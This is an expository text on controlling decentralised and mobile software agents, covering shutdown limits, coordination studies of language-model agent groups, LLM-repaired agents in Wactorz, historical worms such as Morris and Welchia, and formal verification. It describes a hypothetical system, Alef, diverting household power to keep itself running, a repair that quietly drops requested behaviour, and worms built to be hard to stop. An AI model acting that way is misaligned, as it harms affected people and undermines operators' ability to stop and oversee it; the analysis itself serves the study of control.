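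A telephone network differs from these robots in two ways that matter for the proof. The robots' pattern is a final state, and each robot can detect from its immediate surroundings whether it might be in the right place. A telephone network never reaches a final state because calls keep arriving, and a half-full station cannot detect whether calls are failing elsewhere. A proof for the network would need assumptions about future traffic, and the operator would have to know that they were true.

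### Hard limits and shutdown

An operator can also forbid certain actions outright. Karnow, a lawyer concerned mainly with who should pay for the damage such systems cause, argued that this would defeat the systems' purpose. Karnow's example is an imaginary air traffic control system called Alef, which consists of many programs written by different people and constantly changes how they work together.

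Alef might detect that collision warnings sound long before a crash is likely, and start routing aircraft too close to obstacles. It might divert electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running. People can easily add a rule against such a problem once they know about it, but Karnow expected that they would often learn of it only after the damage was done. Adding enough rules to cover every possibility would leave little of the flexibility Alef was built for. Karnow acknowledged that such constraints are "a matter of degree".

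A few rules can leave agents a good deal of choice, as Coppola and de Croon's robots show. Across all 256 views, a robot has 1,024 possible moves into an empty square. For the four-robot triangle, the designers excluded unsafe moves and told robots already in place to stay there, which left 543 moves. The robots chose at random among these, and the proof shows that they would always form the triangle.

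But Coppola warns that safety rules may restrict the robots so much that the group moves in circles forever, so the program has to check for this. An operator who adds a new rule to a working system would need to retest the whole system.

Karnow's argument is strongest when nobody knows what kind of harm to expect. Often, though, an operator can rule out a harmful result without predicting what might lead to it. If Alef has no access to the power supply of nearby homes, it can't divert their electricity. A minimum distance between aircraft works in the same way. These limits might sometimes block an action that would have been justified, but they still let Alef choose among all the routes that keep aircraft far enough apart.

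Shutdown is the most drastic limit, and it doesn't require central control of everything the agents do. Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 definition of a decentralised system allows an operator to broadcast the same signal to every agent, and that signal could be "stop". But the agents' effects may continue after they stop. Schoonderwoerd's tables, for example, kept routing calls after the ants had stopped. This helped callers, but it would be a problem if the operator had stopped the ants because of the tables.

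In Peysakhov and colleagues' system, killing every agent would stop activity only briefly. Unfinished tasks would accumulate food, and the hosts would start creating agents again. The rule that protects the population from accidental extinction would also undo a deliberate shutdown unless the operator switched it off on every host.

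## Do written goals give operators more control than numeric weights?

An operator can now give an agent its goal in words. Instead of setting a cost weight of −0.8, the operator can write "avoid expensive hosts unless many users are nearby" and leave the decision to a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, keeps its records and carries out the actions it chooses.

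A written goal is easier to state than a set of weights, but its effect is harder to calculate. With Wang and Suda's weighted sums, an operator can work out the cost weight at which a cyber-entity stops moving. The operator can't do the same for a goal that uses words like "expensive" and "many". The language model turns the whole prompt into probabilities for the next word, and the program uses them to pick a word at random, so the same agent can act differently in the same conditions. Schoonderwoerd's ants also moved at random, but the operator could read their probabilities in the pheromone tables.

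A language model can also reason about other agents, so an operator could tell an agent to consider what the others are about to do before it copies itself. That might prevent a surplus like the one among Wang and Suda's cyber-entities, but every agent might also reason the same way and decide not to copy itself.

Most of the evidence comes from small games between agents that never move. These games have no hosts, loads or routes, so they can show how written goals affect coordination but not how the goals affect migration. Only Wactorz, a system released in 2026, moves agents from one computer to another.

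### A guessing game with three prompts

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether changing the prompt can change how a group of agents coordinates. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they all hear only "too high" or "too low".

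Agents that all behave alike usually miss the target. Suppose the target is 203 and ten agents all start at 25, for a total of 250. The feedback is "too high", so each agent moves to the middle of its remaining range. Within a few rounds, they have narrowed the choice to 20 or 21, for a total of 200 or 210. To reach 203, three agents must choose 21 and seven must choose 20, but no agent has information about which number it should choose.

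Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each added member cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 8 per cent, so a group of ten had about 56 per cent of the odds of a group of three. If groups of three succeeded 80 per cent of the time, groups of ten would succeed about 69 per cent.

The main experiment used groups of ten, with 200 groups for each of three prompts:

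- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the persona and also told the agent to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

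No group received the instruction to think about others without also receiving a persona, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of combining the two.

### How Riedl measured coordination

To find out whether the agents formed a coordinated group or just a collection of individuals, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but not separately. Suppose a group's next total is too high whenever agents A and B just moved in opposite directions, and too low whenever they moved in the same direction. Neither agent's move alone helps predict whether the total will be too high or too low, but the two moves together always do.

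One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with its members:

synergy score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

V is the group's error (its total minus the target), and X is how far one agent's guess is from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of its ten members' separate predictions. The score can miss synergy when agents behave alike, because the sum then counts the same information several times.

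By this score, only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually showed significant synergy, no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups, which gave a significant result for all three prompts. Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents and tested whether the current guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error.

| GPT-4.1, groups of ten | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
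|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Groups whose agents had distinct habits | Fewest | More | Most |

With the third prompt, agents differed more from one another, but the group became more predictable. Some explained their guesses by what others might do. One chose 8 to cover the lower end in case another agent picked 9 or 10. Riedl concluded that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

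The claim about synergy is less secure. The third prompt produced the fewest groups with significant synergy between pairs, but it was the only prompt to show synergy in a stricter test, which compared the groups with artificial agents that guessed midpoints. Another way of correcting the same data showed synergy under the first two prompts and none under the third. Riedl has reasons for preferring the stricter test, but an operator who chose the other method would draw the opposite conclusion about the third prompt.

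The better-coordinated groups did not solve the game significantly more often. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both did better. A test of whether the third prompt helped by increasing synergy was just short of statistical significance.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using about 100 groups for each prompt. The table shows the share of groups that found the target.

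| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

For the three stronger models, gaps of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Adding a persona seems to have helped Gemini and Qwen3, but there is no sign that telling agents to think about others helped further. The smallest model did worst with that instruction. Its agents usually had distinct habits, but those habits did not complement one another, so most of its groups swung between too high and too low.

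Qwen3 had a problem that no table of weights would have, and that the prompt's author could hardly have foreseen by reading the prompt. It reasons at length before answering, and it often kept repeating the same reasoning because the prompt asked it both to guess the midpoint and to adjust to the other agents. It also got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, since no whole number lies between them. Some of its reasoning mentioned that other agents might have changed their guesses, but it still failed to settle on a number. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a sentence telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering more than once.

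The prompts clearly changed how the groups coordinated, but Riedl had to run hundreds of groups and analyse their guesses to find out how. The prompt told all the agents to help their group reach the number, so they knew the system-level objective. But as with Wolpert and Tumer's shared reward, the objective did not specify what each agent should contribute.

### Telling agents to hold still

Human groups play the same game differently. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared human groups with groups of language models in games with 2 to 17 players and at most 15 rounds. In half of the games, players also learned how far the total was from the target.

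When the total was 10 too high, human groups lowered it by about 8 on average, while language-model groups lowered it by about 14. The language-model groups overshot, much like the agents in the two-host model when their weight was too high. Some people also learned to keep their numbers fixed, which left fewer players to coordinate. In the largest groups, 19 per cent of human players kept the same number for an entire game, while no language-model agent did.

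An instruction may not correct this. When Maini and colleagues told agents in groups of two or three to develop consistent roles and adapt how strongly they reacted, there was no systematic benefit, and most models took longer to find the target. Mixing models within a group made behaviour more varied but did not improve results either.

The researchers had more success with training. They rewarded another model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its previous guess and giving a sensible reason. As training went on, its probability of keeping a guess rose from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Groups often did best with intermediate versions, because agents overshoot if they always change their guesses and can't correct an error if they never do. In effect, training gave the operator a number to adjust, similar to the share of agents that reconsider at each step in the two-host model. The researchers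 tested instructions and training on different models, so the results don't show that training always works better.

### Conventions that no prompt asks for

In the guessing game, agents knew the group's goal but often failed to reach it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested agents on the naming game, which researchers had long used to study how people settle on a shared word. These agents reached agreement across the whole population without knowing they belonged to a group.

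The program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five encounters. Its prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and mentioned one other player, but no wider population.

With all four models tested, the whole population settled on the same letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed. This coordination is emergent in the same sense as the ants' load balancing, because it arose from encounters between pairs and no prompt specified it.

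The populations also favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents did not. In one test with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The choices were still balanced after one encounter, but a bias appeared at the third choice, so an operator who tested only new agents would have missed it. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. In the mirror-image situation, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8 per cent of the time, but the agent chose it only 45.1 per cent of the time. This asymmetry favoured M, successful encounters reinforced its use, and M became the usual convention.

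Agents that always used another letter could overturn an established convention if they made up a large enough share of the population. That share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letters. An operator could also steer a population by inserting agents with fixed instructions, but so could an attacker.

### Did the agents already know the game?

The text that language models learn from may include research on this game. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) described the game to 14 models and questioned them about it. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match was to repeat the same word. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published results. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's rules made agents likely to repeat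 a successful word.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. If agents had stuck to their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would not have agreed. The researchers also pointed out that knowledge of the game does not explain why one letter wins more often than another, or why a small group can overturn a convention.

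This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were following a script, but it does not rule out that their training helped them agree. Later work suggests that shared preferences matter a great deal. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve smaller models, and ten formed conventions.

In five models, the agents agreed suspiciously fast. They had all seen the names in the same order, and their first twenty encounters all matched on the first name in the list. When each agent received its own shuffled list, the agents still agreed on a single name, but needed 75 to 129 encounters instead of 50. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters for every encounter, so this flaw does not affect their results.

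Bin Tareaf also found that details of a prompt could decide whether a convention formed at all. With the model Phi-3, conventions formed in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described the agent's persona, and in none when a table gave the same information. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention with the standard prompt but always did when its persona was self-interested. Across all the games Bin Tareaf studied, presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. But an operator cannot tell in advance when a prompt's layout will matter, and would not expect it to work as a control.

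### When the outcome becomes predictable

Larger populations can be easier to predict than small ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the naming game to eleven pairs of words and tested four models on them. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. This let them study populations of thousands without running the language model at every step.

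The same word won more often in larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on that word, and equations based on the recorded probabilities predicted which word it would be. That threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A test on a small group can therefore mislead an operator about a large one. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the smallest populations shown chose "African" 63 per cent of the time, and the largest always chose it. Interaction could even reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Models with almost identical individual preferences could also settle on different words. Given "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and two on "his".

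Operators can use these results to predict what a population will do if they first measure the agents' responses. The method is practical here because the game has only two words and a short memory, but an agent managing a real network could face too many situations to list.

An agent with a written goal can sometimes behave as if it had numeric weights. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents chose between two opinions after learning how many others held each one. An S-shaped curve described their choices well, with one number for the pull of the majority and another for the agent's own bias. The rule in the two-host model is the same kind of curve, except that these agents were drawn to the majority rather than away from it. The two numbers changed only modestly between groups of 20 and groups of 500. However, the operator can't set these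 numbers directly and has to discover them by experiment.

Populations that mix several models are harder to predict. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the stronger model's convention took over in naming games covering seven model families. It is still an open question whether testing models separately can identify the winner before the population runs.

### Agents that move on command

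*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the agents' programs. A user types a request, such as turning on a lamp when a camera detects a person. The model writes Python code to carry it out, and the system starts each piece as a long-running agent. The agents exchange data by publishing messages under shared topics, so a new agent can use a camera's reports without contacting the camera's agent directly.

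An agent moves only when the operator orders it to, and every move passes through one central machine. The system stops the agent, sends its saved data to the new device, and starts it there from the central machine's copy of its program. This is weak mobility, since the program starts afresh and then loads its data. The old device keeps its copy until the new one confirms that the agent is running. If no confirmation arrives, the agent restarts on the old device. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the central machine that mobile agents were once supposed to make unnecessary. Unlike the British Telecom agents, these agents do not spread themselves over the devices in response to local conditions.

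Kasnesis and colleagues demonstrated the system with a laptop, a lamp and a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer. After setting up the camera and lamp, the user asked for an agent that counted detections and, once the count reached ten, divided it by zero, which causes an error. The user included the error deliberately and added that the system could handle such errors.

When the count reached ten, the agent failed three times in four seconds. The system sent the agent's code and the error report to the language model, which returned a repaired version. The count continued to 11 and 12 without restarting, and the operator then moved the agent to the Raspberry Pi. The demonstration took less than four minutes and cost $0.13 in model use.

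The repaired agent kept running because the model had removed the division. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that "a repair restores liveness, not intent." The model could have kept the division and added code to catch the error, which would have been closer to the request, although the instruction was absurd and many users would be glad to see it removed. The system checks whether repaired code runs and leaves the operator to judge whether it still does what the user wanted.

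The operator does have one advantage over someone prompting the agents in the guessing game, which is being able to read the code an agent follows. Agents on other devices make no calls to a language model, so the counter on the Raspberry Pi followed fixed Python code. Anyone who compared the repaired code with the original request could have seen that the division was missing. Kasnesis and colleagues report a single run and did not systematically measure how well repairs work, so we don't know how often operators would need to make this check.

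## What happened when mobile programs ran on real networks?

Programs were spreading across real networks by the late 1970s, well before the telephone simulations. The best-documented ones are worms, which stay on their host and copy themselves to other computers, whereas a mobile agent normally leaves its old host when it moves. Like mobile agents, worms need hosts that run code from elsewhere, and they follow local rules whose combined effect is hard to foresee.

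### The Xerox worms

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 Alto computers on one network. Many were idle at night and ran a program that tested their memory. Shoch and Hupp (1982) explain in *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* how they used these machines to run a worm. The worm was a computation spread over several computers, with one piece, called a segment, on each.

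A segment looked for idle machines by going up the list of network addresses, starting from its own. When a machine replied that it was idle, the segment sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm's program. This worked only if the machine accepted the request, because other machines could not force an Alto to restart. Each new segment then looked for the next machine, until the worm had enough segments.

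Each segment stored the number of segments its worm required and regularly reported to all the others. If one stopped reporting, the rest assumed it had failed and assigned one machine to find a replacement. A round of reports took 6 messages among three segments, but would have taken 9,900 among a hundred. Most worms were small, and large jobs could use several of them together.

One worm put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another made wake-up calls by telephone and kept its list of calls on several machines in case one failed. A third tested the network connections between as many as 120 computers. When a test ended, each computer waited a random time before requesting the memory-testing program, so that they didn't all send requests to the same server at once.

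In normal operation, the worms showed modest emergent coordination. The simplest ones replaced lost segments without a central controller, and no program specified which machines they would occupy. But each worm's size was planned, since it was written into every segment.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and came back to find that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one, the worm soon took the machine over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted, so that new segments failed as they started. The surviving segments would then have kept searching for replacements, crashing one machine after another. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, where nobody could reach them.

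The researchers briefly lost control, but they had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate program to send a special message over the network, which stopped every segment still running. About 100 dead machines remained around the building.

Worms could also grow too large even when every segment worked correctly, because a segment couldn't distinguish a failed partner from a broken connection. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the equipment in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement. When the connection returns, the worm has four segments instead of two.

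The researchers had trouble choosing how quickly a segment should react. Some worms replaced a segment after a single lost message and later had to remove the extra one. Others reacted so slowly that they were always short of segments, and some died out. Exchanging more information and adding more error checks helped. For instance, a segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving reports would treat itself as faulty and shut down.

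Shoch and Hupp also added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew beyond set limits. After the test period, the worms ran without fault until someone stopped them, in one case for more than a month. The researchers regained control by both improving the local rules and adding a central monitor.

### The 1988 Internet worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread to thousands of computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court upheld his conviction and wrote that the worm was supposed to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. Morris wanted it to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice.

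Too many copies on one machine would have made the worm easy to detect, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by having them falsely answer "yes", so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. According to the court, he underestimated how often the worm would check each computer.

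Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), describes the rule differently. When two copies met on a machine, one was supposed to quit, but one copy in seven never checked for others, making it "immortal". Spafford thinks this was probably the main cause of the overload, but not the only one. A copy that was due to quit spent a long time on other work first, and on busy machines the check could fail, leaving both copies running.

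Both accounts imply that about one arrival in seven stayed on a machine that was already occupied. The chance that a single arrival adds no lasting copy is 6/7, or 86 per cent. The chance that none of ten arrivals adds one is (6/7)¹⁰, or 21 per cent, and for twenty arrivals it is under 5 per cent. On average, n arrivals leave n/7 extra copies, so seventy arrivals leave ten.

The extra copies also visit other machines. Suppose every vulnerable machine is already occupied, and each copy visits one of them per round. The number of copies then grows by a seventh per round, so it nearly doubles in five rounds and rises about a hundredfold in 35. If only one arrival in seventy stayed, the same increase would take about 330 rounds. Lowering the probability that a copy stays therefore delays the overload but does not prevent it.

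The number of copies grows unless they disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. Morris expected them to disappear fast enough because shutting down a computer killed the worm on it, and people typically shut their computers down every week or two. But a copy that visits occupied machines more than seven times in its lifetime leaves more than one successor on average. If copies last a week, their number grows once each makes more than about one such visit a day.

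Spafford's chronology of the worm records over 225 attempts to infect one computer at the University of Chicago in seven and a half hours, all from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded and one in seven copies had kept running, the computer would have ended up with about 32 copies.

Load average measures how many programs are competing to run on a computer. On one machine at the University of Utah, it was normally below 10 but reached 100 within an hour of the first infection. Princeton's main machine crashed at a load of 68. Spafford puts the number of affected machines at 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10 per cent of the Internet. The simple calculation doesn't account for overloaded machines slowing down, which also slows the copies on them.

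Schoonderwoerd's telephone ants ignored their pheromone tables 5 per cent of the time but did no such damage. The host deleted each ant at the end of its trip, so an ant that took an odd route did not add to the number of ants.

When Morris realised what was happening, a friend at Harvard helped him send an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The networks and machines were so overloaded that the message arrived too late. The Xerox researchers had built a stop command into their worms, but Morris had deliberately made his hard to kill. Most computers were back on the Internet by 8 November, although a few copies of the worm were still trying to spread in early December.

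The case shows a loss of control. The copies responded to signs of one another, but the only coordination intended was a limit on their number, and that limit failed. A court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine.

### The Welchia worm

In August 2003, a worm called Welchia, or Nachi, began spreading among Windows computers. Another worm, Blaster, was already exploiting a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Welchia deleted Blaster from the machines it reached, installed the patch and restarted the machines. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* adds that Welchia would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

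To find more machines, each copy sent large numbers of short messages across the network. A single copy did little harm, but thousands could fill a network. Travellers at Vancouver airport had to queue for manual check-in because the worm had disrupted Air Canada's computers. It also interfered with Kentucky's systems for vehicle registration, food stamps and child support. *Urgent: Welchi/Nachi worm and ICMP* (Pearson, 2003), a notice to universities, reports that some of them temporarily blocked all messages of the type that Welchia sent.

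The worst documented disruption was on a US Navy and Marine Corps network. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 of its computers came almost to a standstill. Welchia was supposed to remove the Blaster worm and install a Microsoft patch. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, but did not yet recognise Welchia. The Navy had also been testing the patch and was about to install it.

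Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cited a report that the msblast.d worm had made three-quarters of the Navy network unusable, and called this the "final nail in the coffin" for worms meant to defend computers. The network then had about 97,000 users, so Route Fifty's figures suggest a smaller share, though the damage was still serious. Microsoft said the worm also installed the patch improperly, so its repairs were unreliable.

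Welchia shows replication and loss of control, but no emergent coordination. Each copy carried out its task separately, and the reports mention no limit on their combined traffic. The expiry date would have stopped the worm only after more than four months. Network owners had not agreed to host the worm, so they had to fight it like any other attack.

### Why mobile-agent platforms declined

Commercial enthusiasm for mobile agents had largely passed by the time Welchia appeared. The worms may have made people warier of travelling programs, but there is no direct evidence that they caused the decline. The more likely reasons are security concerns, hosts' reluctance to run foreign code, and the availability of simpler ways to do the same work.

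Permits and restricted environments gave hosts some protection from visiting agents, but agents had no good protection from dishonest hosts. For example, if a shopper's agent carried the highest price its owner would pay, the seller's computer could read that price.

Even a safe agent uses the host's processor and memory, mostly for the benefit of whoever sent it. Shoch and Hupp wrote that their worms depended on the trust of the people whose machines they used. To earn that trust, they gave the worms no code that could write to a local disk. Such trust was possible in one research centre where users and programmers worked together. On the Internet, a machine's owner would have had to trust programs written by strangers and install the right platform before many useful agents existed.

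Simpler alternatives to mobile agents were often good enough. White's file-deleting agent replaced a long exchange of messages, but the distant computer's programmers could instead add a command that deletes every file older than a given date. The user would then send one request and receive one reply. Mobile agents keep their advantage when a task is so unusual that nobody has written a command for it. Web pages could meet much of the remaining need for moving code by sending small programs to the user's browser, where they run without travelling on to other computers.

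Pauloski, Chard and Foster (2025), in *Agentic Discovery*, describe similar disappointments with multi-agent systems in general. They attribute the systems' limited adoption in the early 2000s to problems with scale and robustness and to the difficulty of designing agents that cooperate. They also mention primitive AI methods, incompatible software protocols and limited hardware. Their account covers stationary agents as well as mobile ones, which suggests that movement was only part of the problem.

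There is no evidence that any telephone or Internet company used ant-based routing in production. Nor is there evidence that British Telecom's related agents reached practical use, although Steward had expected them to within two to three years. The published successes of ant-based routing come from simulated networks. Companies do not always publish how they route traffic, so a trial could have gone unreported.

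However, routing did succeed without a central controller. Shoch and Hupp point out that the switching computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, continually exchanged information and adapted when one of them failed or joined. Their programs sent messages but did not move between computers. This supports the view that the case against central control never depended on mobile programs.

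### Agent migration in 2025 and 2026

Language models have revived interest in moving agents between computers, particularly between edge servers, which sit close to users or sensors instead of in a distant data centre. For example, an agent that helps a car's passengers might move from one roadside server to the next as the car travels, so that its replies stay fast.

There is still little research on how well this works. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of systems in which several language-model components cooperate across data centres, edge servers and small devices. Only three focus on keeping agents reachable, preserving their memory or moving them. One analyses the security of communication protocols, the second is about keeping agents reachable behind firewalls, and the third is about managing memory shared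 among machines.

None of the three systems was tested under the conditions that make such methods necessary, such as a vehicle passing from one network to another or a connection that keeps dropping. None of the 45 systems reorganised its team of agents while running. The review covers papers found up to March 2026 and could have missed systems whose designers don't call them agents. Still, 29 of the studies used physical hardware, so reliance on simulation does not fully explain the lack of migration tests.

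Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive AI Agent Placement and Migration in Edge Intelligence Systems*, did build a system that moves agents. It considers a move when the user is too many network links away from the agent's server, or when that server is running short of resources. It then estimates the net gain from each possible destination:

net gain = delay saved − (migration time + weighted overhead) − weighted extra delay to other agents

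The last term matters because an agent may depend on others that stay behind. Suppose a move would save 8 seconds of delay, take 3 seconds, and have a weighted overhead equivalent to 1 second. If it also adds 2 seconds of delay between the agent and its partners, and that delay has a weight of 1, the net gain is 8 − 3 − 1 − 2 = 2 seconds. Doubling that weight reduces the gain to zero. These goal weights belong to the program that plans the moves, not to the agents.

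To move an agent, the system exports its memory, starts a new instance on the chosen server, loads the memory there and releases the old server's resources. It transfers only memory and configuration files, because the destination can already run the agent's code. In the older terminology, this is weak mobility, the kind Wactorz also uses.

The planning program's ants are simulated and never travel over the network. Each ant builds a possible plan by choosing servers at random, favouring those with more "pheromone" and better estimated performance. The program scores the plans, strengthens the pheromone on the good ones and lets the rest fade. After several rounds, a language model checks and refines the best plan. Schoonderwoerd's ants measured congestion by being delayed in it, whereas these ants use resource readings the program has already collected from the servers.

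Wang and colleagues tested the system on servers in Beijing, Shanghai, Guiyang and Singapore. They report that it reduced the delay in deploying agents by 9.5 per cent on average and the cost of migration by 11.5 per cent. They compared it only with simple methods, such as picking a server at random or taking the first with enough room. The test therefore shows that planning helps somewhat, but not that ant-based planning works better than more sophisticated methods.

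### Who decides where agents go?

Wang and colleagues' system appears centralized, though they do not call it that. One planning process collects the readings, compares the servers and orders the moves. The agents run in four cities, so the system is distributed, but they do not choose their own destinations. The agents in Wactorz do not choose theirs either.

The most common arrangement in Moghaddam and colleagues' review, found in 16 of the 45 studies, uses schedulers or coordinating programs to divide work among devices, edge servers and data centres. Seven studies keep the agents' reasoning and actions on the local device or edge server. Those systems can run without a distant controller, but running locally does not make them self-organising groups of mobile agents.

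Some designers expect agents to move more freely in future. In *NANDA Adaptive Resolver*, Zinky, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that rents computing capacity in the same data centre as another agent, moves there for a long exchange and then returns home. They expect the program that decides where to place agents to "start off centralized" and perhaps become distributed later. They call their requirements speculative. Pauloski and colleagues also expect that agents for scientific research will occasionally have to move, and list this among the unsolved technical problems.

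Central scheduling makes goal weights easier to use because an operator can change a weight in the planning program and see the new plan before any agent moves. This was impossible with Wang and Suda's cyber-entities. But the plan relies on readings that can be out of date by the time an agent arrives. If several companies run separate schedulers on the same servers, the schedulers may also send their agents to the same empty server at the same time.

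## What does a statistical reliability guarantee establish?

A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often a system fails, inferred from test runs and stated with a confidence level. An operator might be 95 per cent confident, for example, that fewer than one run in a hundred ends in a breakdown. Operators settle for these bounds because they usually can't check everything a group of agents might do.

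### Too many states to check

In model checking, a program examines every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. For a group of agents, each state includes the condition of every agent and every host, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of agents and hosts.

Five ants on Schoonderwoerd's 30-host telephone network can occupy 30⁵ combinations of positions, or about 24 million. Ten ants have about 590 trillion, and a hundred have about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷. Treating the ants as interchangeable reduces the last figure to about 6 × 10²⁸, which is still far too many to check. Each host also carries between 0 and 40 calls, so 30 hosts have up to 41³⁰ load patterns, and every further host multiplies that number by 41. Many of these patterns can't occur, since a call takes up capacity at every host on its route, but far too many remain. Kouvaros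 and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, say the leading checking programs can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond.

An operator may also want to know that a property holds for any number of agents, because nobody can say how many will be running next month. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system, because a population with no size limit can act as unlimited memory. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) proves this for systems that agents can join and leave. In the proof, the agents store the values of a set of counters, so that the group imitates a simple computer. A program that could check every such group could also answer questions about that computer that no program can answer.

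### Swarms of any size

Some systems are exceptions to this result. Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff, a number of agents for which the answer also applies to every larger group. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015) applies this idea to swarms of identical robots. Their program follows a few robots individually. For the others, it records only whether at least one robot is in each state, not how many are, so the simplified model stays finite however large the swarm is. If a property holds in the simplified model, it holds in every swarm. Otherwise, the program searches for a cutoff, but the search may never end because some systems have none.

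Researchers tested the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep robots within radio contact of one another. A robot that loses contact turns round and drives back. Once it regains contact, it turns left or right at random and carries on. Other researchers had already found that the algorithm could fail with three robots. If two set off east and the third sets off west, the third loses contact and turns round, but it follows the other two at the same speed and never catches up.

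Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes, which proved that the fault remains in every swarm of three or more robots, even though a lost robot would have more chances of meeting another in a larger swarm. Checking swarms one size at a time could not have proved this for every size. Their direct check took 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, and it ran out of time with seven.

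The proof covers robots on a wrapped grid of 25 squares with no rule for avoiding collisions. It shows that the failure can happen at every size, but not how often. The proof would hold whether a robot got lost in half of all runs or in one run in a million.

Later methods relaxed some of the assumptions. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues studied systems that agents can join and leave, which is the closest case to mobile agents that arrive at a host and later move on. They found one class of these systems that a program can always check, and a method for another class that works only in some cases. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* adds probabilities, but its method also works only in some cases. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell,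 2024) covers agents that combine neural networks with written rules.

In Flint and colleagues' 2025 naming games, the outcome also stopped changing once the population of language models exceeded a certain size. The researchers found this size from recorded choices and simulation, without a proof that would apply to other models.

### Counting successful runs
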